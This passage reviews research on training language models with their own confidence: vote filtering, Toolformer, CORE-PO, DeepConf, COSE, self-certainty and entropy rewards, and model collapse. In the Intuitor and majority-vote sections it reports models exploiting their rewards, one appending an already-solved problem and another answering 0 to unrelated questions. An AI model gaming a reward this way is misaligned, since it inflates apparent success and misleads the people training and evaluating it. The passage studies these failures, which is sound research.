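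Because the vote share estimates an answer's total probability under the model, voting fails when the most probable answer is wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three extra samples per answer. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which limits it to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out.

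### Training on the majority answer

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used majority voting to select training data. They gave PaLM-540B the questions from existing training sets without the answers and had it write 32 solutions to each. They then fine-tuned the model on all the solutions that reached the majority answer.

These questions had no minimum vote share, but confidence still affected the mixture. Each question supplied all the solutions in its largest agreeing group, which could be 30 of the 32 or as few as 8. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they contributed less training data than right ones.

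| Test | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3, whether a statement follows from a text | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

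On GSM8K, a single solution from the trained model was nearly as accurate as a vote among many solutions from the original, so training provided most of the benefit of voting. Voting among the trained model's solutions added another 8.6 points. Training on questions from all the sets together also raised accuracy on six tests whose questions the model had not trained on, including SVAMP, where it rose from 79.0% to 82.8%.

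Further experiments on GSM8K tested which parts of the recipe mattered:

- The training data contained each solution in four formats, two with the reasoning and two with only the final answer. Without the reasoning formats, single-solution accuracy reached only 61.6%.
- When the model wrote its own training questions, starting from ten real ones, it reached 66.2% with a single solution and 78.1% with voting.
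- After training, the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Huang and colleagues believe the reason is that training had lowered the entropy of the model's outputs, so it needed a higher temperature to produce varied solutions.
- Sampling 15 solutions for the vote gave nearly the full benefit, and five from the trained model beat 32 from the original.
- The same training data raised a model of 8 billion parameters from 5.0% to 33.4% and one of 62 billion from 29.7% to 57.4%.

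The main experiments did not include training on unfiltered solutions, so they do not show how much of the 17-point gain on GSM8K came from the vote. Some of it may have come from practicing the same type of question in a consistent style.

### Testing a tool call on text that people wrote

Toolformer, a method from Meta, has a filter that does depend on token probabilities, but it applies them to text that the model did not write. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn when to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator or a question-answering system. They worked with GPT-J, an open model of 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web pages:

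1. The model reads a page and, guided by a few examples, proposes tool calls at places where it gives a high probability to starting one.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
3. The program measures how well the model predicts the words that follow on the page, with and without the call.
4. It keeps the calls that help enough, inserts them into the page with their results, and fine-tunes the model on the new text.

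The measurement in step 3 is a weighted log loss over the page's own tokens $x_i, \ldots, x_n$, starting from the position of the call:

$$L(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\ln p(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here $z$ is whatever the program puts in front of the page. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and fall from one third for the next token to one fifteenth for the fifth, and later tokens count for nothing. With $c$ for the call, $r$ for its result and $\theta$ for the threshold, the program keeps a call if

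$$\min\bigl(L(\text{nothing}),\, L(c)\bigr) - L(c, r) \;\ge\; \theta$$

Because of the minimum, a call gets no credit for the wording of its query unless the result also helps. A threshold of 1 requires the weighted geometric mean probability of the next five tokens to rise by a factor of at least 2.7. In one example, the next tokens on a page about the Nile gave the river's length, and a call that returned "6,853 km" scored 2.08, which is an eightfold rise in that probability.

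Toolformer's test is firmer than a model's rating of its own output, because a person has already written the words that the model must predict. In a self-rating, the error that produced an answer can also produce a high rating. If the tool had returned the wrong length for the Nile, the model would normally have assigned a lower probability to the true figure, even if it had assigned a high probability to its own query.

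The test still measures predictability rather than usefulness. A search for "Fast train success", prompted by a page's advertising slogan, scored 0.92 despite returning an irrelevant passage about a rock band's single. A correct translation of a Portuguese phrase scored 0.70 and a helpful calendar lookup 0.33, so any threshold low enough to keep both would also have kept the search. Strict thresholds also discard most of the data. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

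The trained model got 29.4% of SVAMP problems right, compared with 5.2% for GPT-J and 10.0% for the much larger GPT-3. With tool calls switched off it got 6.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the calculator. The method needs text in which the useful information happens to come next. It also needs a model whose owner lets outsiders compute the probabilities of existing text.

### CORE-PO: confidence in the reasoning

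A vote checks only the final answer, so on a multiple-choice question the filter will keep a solution that picks the right option for a bad reason. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer GPQA questions and OpenAI's o4-mini to check the reasoning. Many solutions with a high vote share contained faulty reasoning, even when their answers were right. Solutions whose reasoning Llama rated highly had fewer errors.

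Their method, CORE-PO, bases this rating on P(True), the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether something it wrote is correct. In 2023 Upadhyay and Ginsberg, in *Multi-Method Self-Training*, had suggested using such probabilities to choose pseudo-labels and knew of nobody who had done so. CORE-PO computes the score twice, for the reasoning $r$ and for the answer $a$ given that reasoning, and multiplies the results:

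$$C(r, a \mid x) = C(r \mid x)\; C(a \mid x, r)$$

If the model gives a solution's reasoning 0.6 and its answer 0.95, the solution scores 0.57. Another solution with the same answer but a reasoning score of 0.9 gets 0.86, whereas a vote would count the two equally.

CORE-PO does not discard low-scoring solutions. In each round the model writes five solutions to a question, and DPO, the preference-training method, raises the probability of the higher-scoring solution in a pair relative to the lower-scoring one. In its usual form, DPO minimizes

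$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{p(s^+)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{p(s^-)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^-)}\right)$$

where $s^+$ is the solution with the higher confidence and $s^-$ the other, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The model therefore learns from the order of the two scores and not from their exact values, so a score that is too high everywhere does no harm by itself.

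Jang and colleagues compared CORE-PO with the same kind of preference training based on votes. They trained on questions from the first four sets in the table and used the last two, on predicting the output of Python programs and on a number puzzle, to test whether the gains carried over. These are the accuracies for a single solution:

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, votes | Llama, CORE-PO | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, votes | Qwen, CORE-PO |
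|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.5% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 37.5% |
| MATH, hardest level | 22.6% | 25.1% | 24.6% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| CRUXEval, program output | 34.8% | 43.8% | 47.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Game of 24 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 18.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

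The advantage over voting was largest on Game of 24, at 10.5 points, followed by CRUXEval, at 3.3. Among the four sets used for training, it was largest on GPQA. A lucky guess can look like a success on both GPQA, which is multiple-choice, and Game of 24, where the task is only to decide whether four numbers can be combined to make 24. There was no advantage on the hardest MATH problems, where a wrong derivation seldom ends in the right answer.

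Asking about each step separately and averaging the replies raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 86.8% to 88.5% but lowered its score on GPQA from 35.5% to 34.1%. These changes are about as large as the gains over voting, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from judging reasoning in general.

Training also raised the model's confidence more than its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's average reasoning-level confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of its solutions that o4-mini judged to have sound reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. A threshold fixed before training would have let more errors through afterwards.

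### When correct answers make poor training data

Even a filter with access to the true answers can select harmful examples. In a separate experiment on ARC-Challenge, Jang and colleagues rewarded Llama for every solution that reached the known correct answer. Its answer accuracy rose to 87.4%, but the share of solutions with sound reasoning fell from 79.2% before this training to 73.6%.

The training had shifted the model towards long answers that assessed every option in turn, and it often made a mistake about one of the options it rejected. In one solution, it correctly stated that water freezes at 0°C but added that 32 was the boiling point in Fahrenheit. Adding reasoning-level confidence to the reward raised sound reasoning to 81.9% and correct answers to 88.3%.

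The source of the solutions matters even when the filter keeps only those with correct answers. Upadhyay and Ginsberg also filtered by known answers, using BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Training BLOOM on its own correct prose solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 12.9% to 25.3%. Adding correct solutions that it had first written as Python programs and then translated into prose raised accuracy to 39.3%. A mixture of both kinds, the same size as the prose-only set, still reached 30.4%.

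### The weakest stretch of a reasoning trace

Averaging confidence over a whole reasoning trace can hide the step where the reasoning fails. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried scoring only part of each trace. Its method, DeepConf, selects answers at test time without any training, but it directly tests whether confidence can improve on a majority vote.

They started from a version of self-certainty computed from the most probable tokens at each position. One of their scores averages it over every window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and then takes the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows. Another uses only the last 2,048 tokens. With 512 traces per question, they either weighted all the votes by the average over the whole trace, or kept the top 10% of traces by one of the local scores and held a weighted vote among those. HMMT in the table is a mathematics competition:

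| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted by whole-trace average | Top 10% by weakest stretches | Top 10% by final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6% | 69.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
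| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Weighting by the average changed almost nothing, as in the PaLM experiment three years earlier, which used a different score. Strict filtering by a local score had much larger effects, both gains and losses. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to traces that scored high on confidence but were wrong.

These results do not settle whether a trace's least confident stretch is more informative than its average confidence, because the experiments used the average only to weight votes, not to discard traces. Part of the gain may come from the strictness of the filter. The largest gain in the table is on HMMT, where it amounts to about four problems out of 30. Mallappa also found that the lowest windowed average mostly tracked the length of the chain, which is another reason for caution.

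The number of traces also matters. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) repeated the comparison with 128 traces per question and found that filters of this kind changed the result of the vote only slightly, except when they kept 10% of the traces. That leaves about 13 traces, compared with 51 in the original experiment.

DeepConf is more clearly useful for saving computation. It can stop a trace as soon as confidence in a window falls below a threshold, and stop sampling once the votes agree. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens this way than with a full vote, and its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1%.

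### COSE: giving uncertain judgments less weight

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, used token probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its verdicts instead of its solutions. In their method, COSE, one model writes a question, checks that it is sound, answers it, and judges the answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write better questions and answers. A wrong verdict would reward a wrong answer, so COSE reduces the effect of verdicts the model wrote with low confidence.

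The confidence of a verdict is the average over its tokens of

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H_t}{\ln |V|}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The weight of a training example is the product of the question's quality score, the confidence of the check and the confidence of the judgment, with a floor of 0.1. An illustrated example with values of 0.78, 0.91 and 0.94 gets a weight of 0.67. Another, in which the judge approved a wrong answer, has values of 0.51, 0.62 and 0.31 and gets the minimum.

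The formula makes such low values very unlikely in practice. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a position where two tokens are equally likely still has a confidence of 0.94. An average of 0.31 would require the average token to be as uncertain as a choice among about 3,700 equally likely ones. In real verdicts the confidence terms are probably all close to 1, so most of the variation in the weights would come from the quality score, which the model outputs as a number.

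COSE's headline results are not credible. It reportedly raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 44% to 95%, with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, marking the answers. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on trivia questions rises from 66% to 73% in the results table but falls by 11 points in the account of the training run.

The programming results are more reliable because test programs checked the answers. Average programming accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.3% for the smallest model and by 0.3 to 1.1 points for the other three. Replacing the entropy score with self-certainty or three other measures changed the smallest model's averages by less than one point.

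With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on several mathematics tests peaked after 40 to 60 training steps and then partly declined. Wei and colleagues explain that when a judge is confidently wrong about a type of problem, smaller weights slow the damage but cannot prevent it, because the same errors keep recurring.

### Repeated self-training and model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of ability in a model that trains repeatedly on its own text. Most reports of it involved small models, while most reports of self-improvement involved large ones. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model size explained the difference, using OLMo-2, a family of capable open models whose pre-training text is public.

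In each round, a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens of free text, starting from nothing or from a few tokens of its pre-training data, and then trained on that text. After three rounds that started from nothing, the smaller model's average over six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Every other starting condition also led to a decline. Training the smaller model on the same amount of real text with the same settings improved it, so the settings did not cause the decline.

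They then had the smaller model write three times as much text and keep only a third of it, selected by its own perplexity. This ranks texts in the same way as the mean logprob:

| Training text, one round | Benchmark average | Perplexity on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle | 59.9 | 11.37 |
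| Highest perplexity | 59.5 | 11.40 |

The three filters recovered at most the 0.4 points that unfiltered training had lost, so none improved on the original model. With any of them, the model predicted its original data slightly worse than it did without a filter. The diversity of the generated text did not explain the decline. When GPT-4o compared the model's text with real pre-training text, it chose the real text in a large majority of cases, and that majority grew with each round.

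Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on information that people build into the procedure. The other experiments fit this conclusion. PaLM's self-training used real exam questions, worked examples and a program that compared final answers, and Toolformer's used real web pages and working tools. The free text from OLMo-2 did not answer a question, so it could have a high probability without containing a correct answer.

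### How much probability filters added

The size of the gain depended on what the score measured and on what it replaced. The averages below give equal weight to every pair of model and test in each study:

| Selection by probability | Compared with | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, votes weighted by geometric mean, four tests | Plain vote | 0.0 |
| DeepConf, votes weighted by whole-trace average, 14 pairs | Plain vote | +0.1 |
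| DeepConf, top 10% by weakest stretches, 14 pairs | Plain vote | +1.3 |
| DeepConf, top 10% by final stretch, 14 pairs | Plain vote | +2.3 |
| P(True), best of eight solutions, no training, 8 pairs | Plain vote | +0.3 |
| CORE-PO training, 8 pairs | Training on votes | +1.1 |
| COSE training, programming average, four models | Training on a majority-vote judge | +0.6 |
| OLMo-2, lowest-perplexity text, one round | Training with no filter | +0.3 |

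The eight CORE-PO pairs leave out CRUXEval and Game of 24, which had no results for Qwen. On the same eight pairs, training on votes gained 2.2 points over the untrained models, so P(True) increased the gain by about half, but it required extra runs of the model to rate its solutions.

DeepConf's two larger averages depend heavily on one model, DeepSeek-8B. For GPT-OSS-120B, selecting by the weakest stretches lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average.

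None of these experiments compares a solution's mean logprob, the simplest probability filter, with voting as a way to choose training data for reasoning. The closest evidence is the PaLM voting experiment, where using that score did not improve on counting the answers alone.

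## Confidence as a training reward, 2024 to 2026

A filter's scores affect what the model writes only after the next round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring answers more likely before the model writes the next batch. If repetitive or garbled answers score well, a filter lets through the few that exist, but reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of them at every step.

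In mathematics and programming, models are usually rewarded when their answer matches a known solution or their program passes tests. In 2025 several groups replaced that check with the model's own confidence, so training needed questions but no answers. Short runs did almost as well as runs that rewarded correct answers. Most longer runs produced models that were very confident but much less accurate.

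### Self-certainty

Much of this work uses self-certainty, a score that Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed for picking the best of several sampled answers. For an output $y$ of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $V$, it is

$$\mathrm{SC}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \ln\bigl(|V|\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

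At each position, this uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a uniform distribution is from the model's. The score is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 2.1. If the top probability rises to 0.9997 and the others fall to 0.0001 each, the score rises to 5.5, even though the top token was already almost certain.

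The formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the one the model wrote supplies a single term, so the score mostly reflects how small the probabilities of the other tokens are. Like entropy, the score can only be approximated from an API that lists a few top tokens.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, choosing the most self-certain of 64 answers got 56.7% of the problems right, compared with 49.1% for the first usable answer and 63.4% for a majority vote. On another mathematics test, choosing by perplexity or entropy got no better beyond 16 samples, while choosing by self-certainty kept improving up to 64. The other scores tended to be higher for longer answers, but self-certainty hardly varied with length.

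Combining the score with a vote gave the best results. The answer ranked $r$ out of $N$ by self-certainty received $(N-r+1)^k$ votes, so with 64 answers and $k = 1.2$, the most certain answer received 147 votes and the least certain received one. This weighting raised accuracy on MATH to 64.1%, only 0.7 points above a plain vote. The best $k$ changed with the number of samples. Self-certainty was more useful for writing programs, where voting is impractical.

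### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made self-certainty the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The model writes a group of answers to each question, with scores $u_1, \ldots, u_G$. The update then raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$ according to its advantage:

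$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u_1, \ldots, u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1, \ldots, u_G)}$$

An answer gains only if it scores higher than other answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues found that self-certainty is a rather poor way to compare such answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives scores of 20.00, 20.01 and 20.02 practically the same advantages as scores of 10, 20 and 30. A question with a right-or-wrong reward stops influencing training once all its answers get the same mark, but with self-certainty one answer nearly always scores slightly higher than the rest, so training keeps pushing the model towards higher certainty.

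Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without instruction tuning, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The run made one pass through the problems in 58 steps, with seven answers to each. The last two tests in the table involve programming, on which none of these models trained:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
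| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On the mathematics tests, models trained with either of the two rewards that used no correct answers scored within four points of the one trained with correct answers. Self-certainty produced the best programming results, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model starting to reason in words before it wrote code.

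Much of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K because it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before training. Qwen3-14B started at 48.0%, below the much smaller 3B model, though it probably knew no less school mathematics, and rose to 86.4%. On some programming problems, the 3B model had only repeated a placeholder from the prompt, and it sometimes still did so after training on correct answers.

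Models that already followed instructions gained less on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 68.8% to 72.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rose from 69.1% to 71.0%. But OLMo-2 rose from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH, almost exactly as much as it gained when rewarded for correct answers, so formatting cannot easily explain all of the gains.

Zhao and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn to exploit the score when a fixed copy of the original model computes self-certainty. Around step 100, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but the answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they updated the scoring model along with the trained model, so they concluded that updating the scorer prevents exploitation. However, their main runs lasted only 50 to 117 steps.

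### Entropy and majority-vote rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list more than a dozen methods that reward a model for its own confidence or for agreement among its answers. Four of the rewards recur in later comparisons:

| Reward for an answer | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\mathrm{SC}(y \mid x)$ | Intuitor |
| Low entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | RENT, EM-RL |
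| Mean logprob | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t$ | EM-RL |
| Majority vote | 1 if it matches the most common answer, otherwise 0 | TTRL |

RENT (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) and EM-RL (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reward a model for low entropy in its predictions. This is the 2004 method of entropy minimization without the labelled examples that kept it tied to correct answers. TTRL (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses self-consistency as the reward.

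Zhao and colleagues compared several of these rewards under the same conditions as Intuitor. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with a low-entropy reward as with self-certainty, but over two passes through the data its accuracy then declined steadily with the entropy reward and held steady with self-certainty. The 1.5B model was already prone to repetition, and within a few updates the entropy reward made it write the same character whatever the prompt.

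Logprobs did no better as rewards. Rewarding the summed logprob quickly made the 3B model's answers very short, and its accuracy collapsed. Rewarding the mean logprob made the 1.5B model's answers too long, and its accuracy fell. Filters based on these scores have the same biases, but using the scores as rewards also changed how the models wrote.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own judgments cannot add information that the model lacks, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can still help. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, whereas finding its most probable answer among all possible texts is computationally intractable in the worst case. Good answers may therefore have the highest probability and still seldom appear when the model samples. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for moving a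 model towards the answers it already rates highest.

The idea was tested without training by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest summed logprob. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on answers selected this way also improved accuracy on some of the tasks.

The effect of a logprob reward can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $b$ maximizes

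$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting one. Collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

$$-\,b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)} \;+\; b \ln Z, \qquad q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities $q$ add up to 1. Training cannot change $Z$, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The best trained model is therefore $q$ itself. If the reward is the starting model's logprob, $r(y) = \ln p(y)$, then $e^{r(y)/b} = p(y)^{1/b}$ and

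$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\,1 + 1/b}$$

With $b = 1$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and dividing by that total gives the second column of results below. A weaker penalty has a stronger effect:

| Answer | Before training | After, $b = 1$ | After, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
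| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |

This calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. With $b = 1$, accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 66% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 24% if B is correct. With $b = 0.1$, B almost disappears even if it is correct.

Average accuracy can still improve. Suppose the model has these probabilities on every question, and that A is correct on 60% of the questions and B on the other 40%. Accuracy starts at 42%, rises to 49% with $b = 1$, and approaches 60% as the penalty weakens. Sharpening can raise the accuracy of a single answer only to that of the model's most probable answer. As accuracy nears that limit, the model stops giving correct answers to questions where its most probable answer is wrong.

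The derivation keeps the reward fixed, whereas most of these methods recompute it from the model in training. With the current logprob $\ln \pi(y)$ as the reward, the objective becomes

$$(1-b)\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y) \;+\; b\sum_y \pi(y) \ln p(y)$$

For any $b$ between 0 and 1, both terms are largest when $\pi$ puts all its probability on the answer that was most probable at the start, however small its lead. Zhao and colleagues used penalties of 0.01 or less. This result doesn't strictly apply to their reward, self-certainty, but a penalty that weak offers little protection.

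He et al. proved a similar result for majority voting. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/b}$. With $b = 1$, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, but the probability still converges to 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. This is the confirmation bias described earlier, because the probability converges to 1 even when the majority answer is wrong.

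To test whether real training behaves this way, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the mean logprob as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence rose. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### What happened in longer runs

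He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competition sets. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question for five different rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. With the most stable settings they found, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

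The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too brief, while the mean logprob and entropy rewards made them repetitive. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found self-certainty far less durable. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, and the self-certainty reward led to collapse in every combination of model and subject. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pre-training on mathematics, lasted about 200 steps on mathematics. Some of the difference may arise because He and colleagues had tuned the training settings separately for each reward.

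Majority voting produced lasting gains only in the mathematics-specialized model. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. In one case, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose before it answered 0. All the sampled answers agreed, so it received the full reward.

Wrong labels alone do not explain this collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed throughout training, so answering 0 to everything would have earned almost no reward. Under majority voting, the labels change as the model changes, so any answer counts as correct once the model gives it often enough.

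*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on self-certainty and Intuitor. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 problems and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with the entropy reward. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. A reward based on test results raised accuracy to 15.4% at step 100, with no sign of collapse.

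By step 100, the average answer under the confidence rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on test results. The models trained on confidence had stopped doing most of their reasoning. In some other runs, the entropy and logprob rewards instead lengthened answers to the maximum allowed.

Training on self-certainty also made the score less useful as a filter. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, and self-certainty separated them less well than it did in the model trained on test results. But Zhao and colleagues had found that Intuitor gave the clearest separation after their much shorter runs on mathematics.

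Jin and colleagues also trained with random rewards as a control. With a longer limit on answer length, the 1.5B model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench after training with random rewards and 14.5% after training with the best confidence reward. Zhao and colleagues had found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so how much harm they do depends on the model.

These results are easier to reconcile when set out by the length of the run:

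| Study | Model and task | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Self-certainty | No collapse in 58 steps |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, programming | Self-certainty | Decline after about 50 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, science | Majority vote | Collapse after 500 steps |
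| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Most stable settings tried | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |

The number of questions and answers per training step differs between studies, so step counts are only roughly comparable. Even so, the original Intuitor experiment stopped before the step count at which most later runs failed.

### What predicts success or collapse

The sharpening argument implies that the starting model matters most, because training makes the answers it already favors more probable. He et al. built a test on this idea. They trained seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families on majority votes, with settings chosen to speed up failure, and recorded the step at which the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. This took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that took longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and the test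 required generating 5.6 times less text than running that training on all seven.

He and colleagues define the reward's accuracy as its agreement with a reward based on correct answers, so measuring it requires correct answers, although they present this as a test that requires none. Seven models are also too few to establish how reliable the prediction is.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the starting model that would explain the differences. Faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer, was a better predictor than variety in the model's answers. On mathematics, another language model judged Llama's correct answers to be faithful much less often than Qwen's. Llama seemed to be memorizing answers and attaching reasoning that did not lead to them. Variety did not explain the differences, since Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's and it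 still learned less.

They then tried to change the outcome by training Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning written out. The majority-vote reward then improved the model substantially. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work, even with the extra mathematical text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although learning to write long reasoning changes more about a model than its faithfulness.

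The number of training problems also affects whether accuracy collapses. He et al. trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 32. They suggest that training on a small set makes the model confident in its answers to those problems without changing how it answers everything else.

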